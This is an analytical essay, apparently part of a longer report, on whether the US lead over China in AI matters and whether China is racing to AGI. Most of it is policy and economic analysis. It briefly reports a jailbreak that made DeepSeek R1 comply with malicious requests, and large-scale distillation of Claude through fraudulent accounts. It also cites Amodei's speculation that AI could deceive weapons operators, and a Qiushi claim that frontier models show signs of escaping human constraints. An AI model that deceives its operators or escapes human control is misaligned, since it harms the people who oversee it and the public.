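Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects something similar. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI copies that each match a brilliant human expert. He thinks a state without one would have about as much chance against it as mice against humans. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he wrote that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Taken literally, that compresses more than four centuries of weapons development into three years, over ten times Aschenbrenner's rate. Neither man derives his rate from data, and both rates are best read as ways of saying "very fast".

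Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies. Tegmark, a physicist and critic of the idea, notes that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, call this strategy the "entente". Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to everyone else. They would defend each other with AI, coordinate their safety rules and promise not to use AI for repression at home. Amodei wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion to grow steadily until, ideally, the whole world has joined. Aschenbrenner proposes a similar ending, in which America waits until it has clearly won and then offers China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting its rules.

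Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, called Amodei's picture of good democracies stopping bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objected to his handing powerful AI to the American military. Amodei shares some of this worry. He warns that a democratic government could turn these tools on its own citizens and wants legal limits to prevent it. He also grants that an autocracy could use AI to entrench itself at home even if no country could overpower another, so a lead would not necessarily help the people living there. The coalition is probably the weakest part of the plan. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the 2024 forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, has advised policymakers to read Amodei with some scepticism because his company's value depends on the policies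 he discusses.

### Markets, standards and military power

A lead could be worth having even if it never let either country dominate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case for a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company thinks the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, and describes a continuing contest over who has the best models, who adopts AI fastest at home, whose technology the world runs on and who stays politically stable while the economy changes. It argues that advantages reinforce each other, because the country with the best models attracts customers, allies and researchers, who help it stay ahead and give it more say over the rules.

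Some recent evidence supports the military part of this argument. Software can be deployed faster than ships can be built, and Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new capability "in weeks, not years". Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and chain them into attacks. The organisations that got the model in April included the makers of Firefox, who fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had developed such a model first, China's government could have used those flaws before they were fixed. Three months later, Kimi K3 still produced no attacks of the most serious kind in the British and American test described above. A lead of months therefore gave defenders a useful head start, though they need another one whenever a stronger model appears.

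The economic part of the argument is weaker. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that AI products have few network effects. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which makes it hard for a latecomer to win them away. Chatbot users don't benefit in this way from other people using the same product, so they can leave whenever something cheaper or better comes along. Arbel and Tokson cite a leaked memo in which a senior Google engineer wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against competitors. They admit that there are good arguments on both sides and that a moat may yet appear. They conclude that an American lead is worth about as much as a lead in any other global industry, which governments routinely weigh against safety and other concerns.

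Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario also suggests that having the best model may not be enough to win the world's customers. In it, Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries in 2028 and fill them with second-tier models. Chinese AI is still a few months behind, but it spreads because it is cheaper and good enough.

### A lead as time for safety

People who fear losing control of AI can want a lead because it would let the leading country slow down, not because it would help that country win quickly. Aschenbrenner argues that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to delay for six months at a critical moment and check that its systems are trustworthy, or to move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. With a two-year lead, it could do this and stay ahead. He expects that a country with only a two-month lead would rush on regardless,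 for fear of being overtaken.

If the rival makes all its own progress, a six-month pause by the leader uses up a six-month lead and leaves 18 months of a two-year one. But tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that a rival that learns from the leader slows down when the leader does. If half of the rival's progress came from copying, the same pause would shorten the lead by about three months. Today's lead might therefore allow a longer pause than its length suggests.

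A lead improves safety only if the leading country is also the more careful one. Anthropic offers some evidence that American laboratories are more careful. Only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI applied a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This is good evidence about misuse by customers, but neither country has much evidence that its developers could keep control of a superintelligence.

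The leader also has to be willing to use up its lead. It can use a month of lead to dominate a rival or to check its own systems, but hardly both. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that striving to be first pushes governments to cut safety practices, and that humanity could then lose control of AI whichever country won. When Trump was asked in September about slowing down, he treated the lead as something to keep. A government with that attitude gets no safety from a lead, whether it is six months or two years.

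In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say they think a slowdown would probably be good if everyone at the frontier joined in and could check on the others, but that a company pausing alone would mostly just change who is in front. They add that checking would be hard because training a model is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever cheated could take the lead.

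### When AI speeds up AI research

Aschenbrenner's "mere months" and Amodei's "runaway advantage" rest on the same mechanism. AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and better systems do more of it, so each improvement takes less time than the one before. But improvements usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. How much a short lead matters depends on which effect is stronger.

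A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the leader's AI takes six months to double in capability, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path six months later, without copying anything.

If *r* is one half, the doublings take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. The leader finishes the entire infinite series at month

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 6 / (1 − ½) = 12.

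At that moment the rival has completed one doubling. If *r* is 1.5, successive doublings take 6, 9, 13.5 months and so on, so the same six-month lag matters less and less. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than the rival at the end of each of its doublings.

| Leader's doublings so far | Each half as long: month | Leader's advantage | Each 1.5 times as long: month | Leader's advantage |
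|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.0 times | 6 | 2.0 times |
| 2 | 9 | 2.8 times | 15 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 10.5 | 4.8 times | 28.5 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 11.3 | 8.7 times | 48.8 | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 11.6 | 16.7 times | 79.1 | 1.1 times |

In the middle case, where *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months, and the leader stays twice as capable as the rival for as long as the trend lasts.

Nothing real doubles infinitely often, so in the fast case some limit, perhaps the supply of chips or electricity, would stop the leader before month 12. The rival would hit the same limit six months later and draw level. So even explosive growth gives a country with a six-month lead only about six months of enormous superiority. To make that superiority permanent, the leader would have to act against the rival during that time, or seize resources the rival would need to catch up. Arbel and Tokson say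 this could involve conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation until it submits. They think politicians who talk of winning should say openly whether they mean this.

### Which case looks nearer in late 2026

The measurements so far match neither extreme. Favaro and Clark report that the length of software task AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. That is a clear acceleration, but a milder one than in the fast column, where the doubling time would fall from seven months to three and a half, then to under two, then to under one.

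Their own examples don't show the doublings getting shorter over the past two years. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish a slowdown, and METR's measure is reaching its limit, since the group could say only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours. Progress on Epoch AI's index has sped up since September 2024, so a six-month lag now means a gap of seven points, up from three.

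Steady doubling therefore best describes the record so far. At four months per doubling, a country six months ahead can give its AI systems tasks about 2.8 times as long as its rival can, and that ratio stays constant.

The argument for expecting shorter doublings comes from inside the laboratories. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. In the second quarter a typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code without regard to its quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

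Writing code and running experiments are only part of research. People still make most of the decisions about what to work on, though Claude's research judgment is improving. Anthropic tested this judgment by finding 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asking Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

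The parts that AI cannot do yet limit the whole, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90 percent of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 10 percent alone, the whole job goes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

times faster, and no amount of further speed in the automated part could push it past ten. Anthropic has already run into this, because its staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. If AI took over the remaining 10 percent too, that ceiling would vanish, and the limit would become the amount of computing power. Arbel and Tokson expect hardware and electricity to be the final bottlenecks and doubt that self-improvement will be explosive, since diminishing returns are normal in technology. Favaro and Clark accept that progress could flatten out but think it unlikely, because nothing they can measure has yet begun to.

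Professional forecasters' estimates are a poor guide to dates, because they have changed repeatedly, sometimes by years within months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it now expected less help from AI before that point. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its date for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything about a year and a half earlier. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 and then coming to expect faster.

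In the AI Futures model, as described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the extra research speed that AI provides grows roughly exponentially at first, and its doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation of coding. If that is right, the record so far would look steady whether or not progress speeds up sharply later. A six-month lead could then have modest value for years and become very valuable in the last few months before full automation. Doubling times seem more likely to shorten than lengthen over the next year or two, but for them to halve repeatedly, AI would need to take over nearly all of the research.

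The toy model also assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader's AI. This is already false, because Chinese laboratories can use American models in their own research, as Anthropic complains. Any speed-up from a model on public sale reaches both countries. An American laboratory could keep the speed-up to itself only by not selling the model, and so giving up the revenue.

### Copying and distillation

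AI know-how spreads in several ways. Google published the design behind modern language models, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built small versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly assigned teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. Sometimes competitors only need to know that something can be done. OpenAI said little about how it made o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude from such cases that when a leader speeds up, its competitors tend to speed up too as a result.

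Distillation is the most disputed of these routes. A developer sends a stronger model, the teacher, a very large number of questions, records the answers, including any worked reasoning, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar ones. This is much cheaper than starting from nothing, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments and data that make the answers good. Companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. American laboratories forbid competitors to distill theirs, so a competitor that does so has to disguise it.

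Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson report that, by Anthropic's count, the companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for each to pass for a busy customer. Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it sells Claude and wants Congress to act, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Anthropic also quotes a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, who called distillation a shortcut that saves laboratories from building their own sources of training data.

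The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the student models learned from them. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of Kimi's or DeepSeek's ability came from Claude and how much came from their own engineers. Distillation also has built-in limits, since the student needs substantial computing power of its own and can't copy a model that the public can't access. A company that only copied could approach the leader but not pass it.

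These limits fit the record, since the lag on Epoch AI's index has never closed in more than three years. Leaks explain well why the American lead stays short, but they don't show that it will disappear.

Theft could end a lead much faster. Aschenbrenner, who wants a long lead, is as worried about leaks as those who doubt a long lead is possible. He thinks someone could pass on the key methods for building a frontier model in a one-hour call, and that a spy who stole the trained model would wipe out the lead at once. He proposes guarding AI laboratories like military secrets. Arbel and Tokson doubt that private companies racing each other will ever be that secure.

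### Leads that lasted decades

Some technological leads have survived determined efforts to copy them. Arbel and Tokson themselves name two: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on chips. These leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers learn on the job and can't easily write down. China has spent heavily on its chip industry but still lacks the lithography machines.

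AI depends on both kinds of knowledge. Methods spread through papers, conversations and staff who change jobs, while chips come from factories that almost nobody can reproduce. A long American lead would therefore most likely come from computing power. Anthropic argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, so an advantage in chips grows into an advantage in everything else. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls by half relative to Nvidia's total computing power, to 2 percent in 2027.

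So far America's advantage in chips has been much larger than its advantage in models. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented data centres and distillation for the difference, and expects the lead to grow to one or two years if the government stops them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner was less confident in the chip advantage. He thought China could do well enough with older chips and might outbuild the United States, since it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total.

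Sebastian Mallaby notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that the United States relies on other countries for parts of its supply chain, including lithography machines from the Netherlands and chip factories in Taiwan. He finds it more useful to think about choke points than about complete independence. Choke points are places in a supply chain where one country has a strong position. On that view, America's allies hold part of its most durable advantage, which lasts only as long as they cooperate.

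### Whether nuclear weapons still deter

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities even as it loses a war. A decisive strategic advantage over China would therefore require a way to disarm it. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide several. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

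James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that the defender could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so they would be hard to hack.

Having many missiles also helps the defender. Suppose a country hides 100 missiles, and an attacker can destroy each one with 99 percent probability, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker would still more likely than not face retaliation. Its odds would be much better if a single failure could disable the whole force, such as a failure of the system that transmits launch orders.

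Amodei suggests that AI might cause failures like that by misleading the people who operate the weapons or blinding the satellites that detect an attack. It might also take over a country so gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, that no moment seemed to justify a nuclear response. He doesn't claim to know that any of this would work, only that "it seems too high stakes to take a risk". This precautionary argument can support effort to stay ahead even if the probability is low. But the same reasoning also supports slowing down to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, where the stakes are at least as high.

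Fearon seems to have the better case for AI that we can foresee in some detail, because finding every hidden missile is a physical problem as well as an intellectual one. Nobody can say much about an AI as far beyond humans as humans are beyond gorillas. It is even more doubtful that a six-month lead would be enough, since the leader would have to invent, build and deploy the means of disarming its rival before the rival had comparable AI.

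### Invention and adoption

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, doubts that either country will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he divides the competition into separate areas: the best models, computing infrastructure, the technology other countries use, and AI in physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. Kahl expects the two countries to divide the lead unevenly, with American companies keeping the best models and most of the computing power while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology abroad and put AI into machines.

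Aschenbrenner would reply that a superintelligence could also design the robots and factories, so a lead in models would become a lead in everything. Kahl is describing AI that is a very useful tool, and his forecast fits the evidence well for that kind of AI. It would fail if one country automated research and engineering long before the other. Much of the disagreement over premise 2 is about which of these kinds of AI to expect.

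Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, goes further and questions whether inventing a technology first has ever made countries powerful. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the economic balance shifts towards the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every industry. Germany led the world in chemistry, then the most glamorous industry, in the late nineteenth century. But the United States pulled ahead economically, Ding argues, because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and put machine tools to work across its factories. Spreading the technology took decades, so a head start of a few months in inventing it would have made no difference.

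Others have reached similar conclusions about AI. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races, including the integration of AI into the economy and into national security organisations. The Lowy Institute quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese industry, who calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage". He thinks the United States should build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and work out how to get companies and workers to use AI. Anthropic ranks model quality first, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

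AI may spread faster than machine tools did, since a company can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Amodei reports that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, but he expects adoption to take years in some places. A hospital or an army has to change its procedures, retrain its people and decide who is responsible when the AI is wrong, and a better model does little to speed up these changes. If they take five years, a country that starts them a year earlier gains more than one whose models are six months ahead.

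## Whether China is trying to win the same race

If a country's power comes from adopting AI, its government could reasonably care less about having the best model. Many specialists think China's government takes this view. "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI", wrote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, in a 2025 article for The Wire China. If they are right, premise 3 of the gap argument, that the rival is pursuing the same lead, fails in its usual form.

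Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the wider argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries are rivals and will remain so for now, but they reject the story that both governments are racing towards a technology that would let the winner dominate the loser. They argue that the actual race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

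### Signs of a race to AGI

Five things would suggest that a government is racing to AGI: it names AGI as a goal in plans its officials must carry out, gathers scarce chips into one or a few large projects, spends at least as much as the leading laboratories, keeps the results secret, and gives its armed forces a large part in the work. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, had all these features, with uranium and plutonium in place of chips.

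Official statements are the weakest evidence of China's aims, since a government can play down its ambitions to avoid alarming a rival or exaggerate them to motivate officials. Spending on chips and data centres is better evidence of its priorities because they cost a lot. The lack of a visible project doesn't rule out a secret one, but a large secret project would have to take chips from companies that are already short of them, and somebody would probably notice.

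Claims that China has a national AGI project have a poor record. According to a New Yorker report recounted by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

The American government doesn't fit the description very well either. It leaves AGI to private companies and, as Rendall and colleagues point out, has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That would be an odd decision for a government that thought losing would be final. In both countries, then, the state's goals are separate from the laboratories' goals.

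### What the government says it wants

According to the USCC paper, China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI is mostly about using AI, in manufacturing, healthcare, transport, public administration and the armed forces.

The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025, goes further in the same direction by organising AI policy around adoption. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes its goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030. The official target is narrower, a penetration rate of more than 90 percent for applications such as smart devices and AI agents. China could meet either target with models a year behind the frontier.

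The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times by VandeHei's count, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power. On AGI it says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as a cautious phrase that commits the government to nothing specific. That seems fair, because the plan uses more urgent language elsewhere, calling for "extraordinary measures" to get round American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Still, the phrase goes further on AGI than the AI+ Initiative did seven months earlier.

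These documents are easy to misread in translation. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, puts "general" before "artificial", and is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" than to AGI. According to the USCC paper, official documents use it to mean broadly capable AI, without equating that with human intelligence, and emphasize uses such as raising factory productivity. A translated plan that mentions "AGI" may therefore be a policy for industrial software. Chinese laboratories use the same term for something much closer to what OpenAI means by AGI, so readers have to judge the meaning from context.

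Chinese officials' favourite comparisons for AI also point towards adoption. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has likened it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Beijing Review, a state magazine, used the same three examples in *A vision for AI development* (2026). Countries gained from electricity by wiring up their factories, not by having it a few months before everyone else, much as Ding would predict. In his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi called AI a new engine of world growth and said its development should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026).

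Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks China's leaders want to know what AI can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next few years. In an interview with Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, he said that Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem into a story about how near AGI is, while China's leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". But he also called AI "far and away the technology they care the most about".

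### Chips, money, secrecy and the army

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries at once, rather than AGI. He described Chinese developers as running different races, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines such as robots. China's use of its chips and money mostly supports his account.

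Transformer reports that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. There is plenty of building, though. The city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity in the second half of 2026, according to Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory*. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second, so if the target counts the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, it equals roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose one laboratory had all of it and used it at 40 percent efficiency. It could repeat the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-5 in

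6.6 × 10^25 / (0.4 × 5 × 10^19) ≈ 3.3 million seconds,

or about 38 days. A single city's half-year programme would therefore be enough to train a model on the scale of the American frontier of 2025. Deng's article links the new capacity to a "token economy", in which data centres sell the output of AI models, and that suggests many users sharing it. A state racing to AGI would be more likely to hand it to one laboratory.

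Chinese spending is far below American spending. The USCC paper cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates for 2025 of at least $350 billion for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. A Bank of America estimate puts the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, still under a third of the American one. By April 2026 the four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, according to Chan. Bloomberg had expected Chinese spending to stay flat. The state-owned Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment, less than half of what the American companies spent in 2025.

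Leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and detailed technical reports, which help everyone, including American competitors. This is even harder to reconcile with a race for lasting dominance. A government that expected one of these models to decide the balance of power would presumably stop the laboratories from publishing them. However, Reuters reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. This suggests that officials think these people know things worth protecting, though a government might do the same for any valuable industry.

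The best evidence of some kind of race comes from China's army. The country's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and Chinese military writers have discussed "intelligentized" warfare at length, meaning fighting in which AI finds targets, directs groups of drones and helps commanders decide faster than the enemy can. Chan also told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

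Few military uses of AI require AGI. A drone that recognises a tank needs a small, reliable model that works when the enemy jams its radio, and the country with the best chatbot does not necessarily have the best drone. An argument about a gap in military AI can therefore hold even if China has no interest in AGI. But it would depend on the gap between the systems the two armies have in the field, which no public benchmark measures.

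### What the companies want

Chinese laboratories talk much more like American laboratories than the Chinese government does. Thompson reports, citing a leaked transcript from a closed investor meeting in May 2026, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot says its goals are AGI and globalisation. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

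Some companies now also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). In March, Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's models, told policymakers and investors that her field had begun to see an "actionable path" to models that improve themselves, according to *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

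So the claim that only American companies are racing to AGI looks weaker than it did in 2025. Transformer replies that Chinese companies' investment is a fraction of their rivals'. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap between the biggest training runs of 2025 was even larger. By the USCC paper's figures, xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These numbers are good evidence about the companies' chances of reaching AGI first, but a company can sincerely want to get there first without having the money to do it.

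Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that an AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that each country imagines an AGI made from what it already has, which is factories and robots for China and chips for the United States. If she is right, a comparison of language models could leave out much of China's work on AGI.

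### The case that China is racing after all

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself "an outlier" for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He says they see themselves as fast followers, letting American laboratories deal with the hard problems of safety and security and expecting to build on the results. If he is right, low spending is weak evidence against ambition, because a fast follower can spend much less than the leader, and publish its work, while still intending to match the leader soon afterwards.

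Another possibility is that China emphasises adoption because it has no choice. A government that couldn't get enough advanced chips would praise efficiency and practical uses whether or not it wanted AGI. The USCC paper leaves open whether China's approach is a "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer chips and less capital. This explains China's current behaviour well, but it also implies that the behaviour might change if the shortage ended. If the state directs most of Huawei's additional chips to one or two laboratories over the next year or two, necessity was the better explanation.

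Other analysts read Chinese research programmes as a long-running drive for general AI. In a 2022 report, William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 30 Chinese institutions working on parts of the problem, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Anyone tracking only language models would miss much of this work. But 30 institutions pursuing different ideas look more like a normal research system than a crash programme. The USCC paper also cites the same report for the broader, less human-centred meaning of the Chinese term for general AI.

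Luo gave her speech in March, before Claude Mythos Preview or Kimi K3 was announced, so those models did not start the Chinese talk of self-improvement. Official Chinese discussion of AI's dangers has changed more clearly since they appeared. In September VandeHei wrote that China doesn't get worked up about rogue AI ending humanity and worries most about AI turning against the regime. He cited a warning that month from Chen Yixin, the head of Chinese intelligence, about "cognitive warfare" and threats to political and ideological security.

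Two months later a much broader warning appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

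The article can support either side. A leadership that believes in an intelligence explosion has a reason to avoid a race, but also a reason to want to get there first, as Biden's officials did from similar beliefs. Qing Yuan calls for better safety technology and more international cooperation, and proposes neither a crash programme nor a slowdown. A shorter version, Qiushi Online's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the original appeared, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that both leaders wanted to keep people involved in decisions about the use of force, though jacquesthibs found little further detail in the brief Chinese account.

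On balance, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Chan and Sheehan still seem right about the Chinese state. It wants a strong AI industry for its economy, its army and its independence, but has no visible programme to reach AGI before the United States. Their view fits the companies less well, since several plainly want AGI. Someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage can reply that the companies' ambition is enough, because the Party could take over a laboratory that succeeded. Aschenbrenner expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI eventually. This reply weakens premise 3 to the claim that China could soon join the race, perhaps because talk of a race persuaded it to, as Rendall and colleagues suggest. How soon it could join depends largely on chips.

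### How Chinese writers use the gap

Chinese leaders also invoke the gap, usually to argue for self-reliance in chips. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to face up to the gap and redouble their efforts, and called for concentrated work on high-end chips and basic software. American export controls made this argument much more persuasive by showing that a foreign government could cut off China's chip supply.

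China has put money and effort into making its own chips. Chan, who doubts that the state is racing to AGI, calls its chip programme "Manhattan Project-like". Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent. Within one or two years, Chinese chipmakers aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year (wafers are the silicon discs from which chips are cut). They still have to use older printing machines, which spoil more of the chips and make each one more expensive. If Chinese AI has a crash programme, it is the one for chips, and it is meant to end dependence on the United States. Success would also remove the main obstacle to a race for AGI.

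Liang drew a different lesson from the gap. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he said that people often put China a year or two behind America, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He thought China would always be a follower unless that changed. If he is right, China needs basic research and patience with it, and more chips alone would not be enough.

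Since the release of Kimi K3, writers in China have had more reason to argue that the gap is small. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"; Zhou, 2026) takes the recent Chinese models as evidence that the gap keeps narrowing and that cheap models with published weights seriously challenge closed American ones. It also reports a widespread view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on growth, which would favor China. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents K3 as a member of the "China team". It discusses the model under a heading about building a foundation for governance through "strength at home", using technical success to support China's claim to help write the world's rules.

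Qing Yuan writes instead about the gap between rich and poor countries. Citing the World Bank, the article says that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of venture capital in the industry. It blames export controls by unnamed countries for widening the gap. This places China among the countries being left behind, although it is one of the two leading producers of models. The complaint about poor countries' access to AI is still reasonable, and it gives China an argument that may appeal to governments that do not care which country leads a benchmark.

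### Stereotypes of China

Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that American talk of an AI arms race draws on anti-Chinese racial rhetoric. Her title refers to the "yellow peril", an old racist fear that people from East Asia would overrun the West. She connects its modern form with the idea of a "clash of civilizations", which turns a rivalry between two governments into one between two kinds of people. Transformer makes a related complaint, without alleging racism, that Americans project their own fears and dreams of AGI onto China.

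These stereotypes may help explain why so many people accepted premise 3 on so little evidence. Someone who already thinks of China as a single actor bent on domination will see no need to read its Five-Year Plan, and won't notice that Alibaba, the planning commission and the army have different goals.

People can have reason to worry about the Chinese state without making assumptions about Chinese people. The state censors what Chinese models may say about politics, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke acknowledge, its army plans to fight with AI, and its intelligence chief describes AI as a threat to the security of the political system. All this can be learned from official documents and the models themselves, and would be reason to worry about any powerful government. Many Chinese citizens have more to fear from the state than Americans do. One way to test an argument for concern is to substitute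 another country's name. If the argument works only for China, it may depend on assumptions about Chinese people rather than on what the government does.

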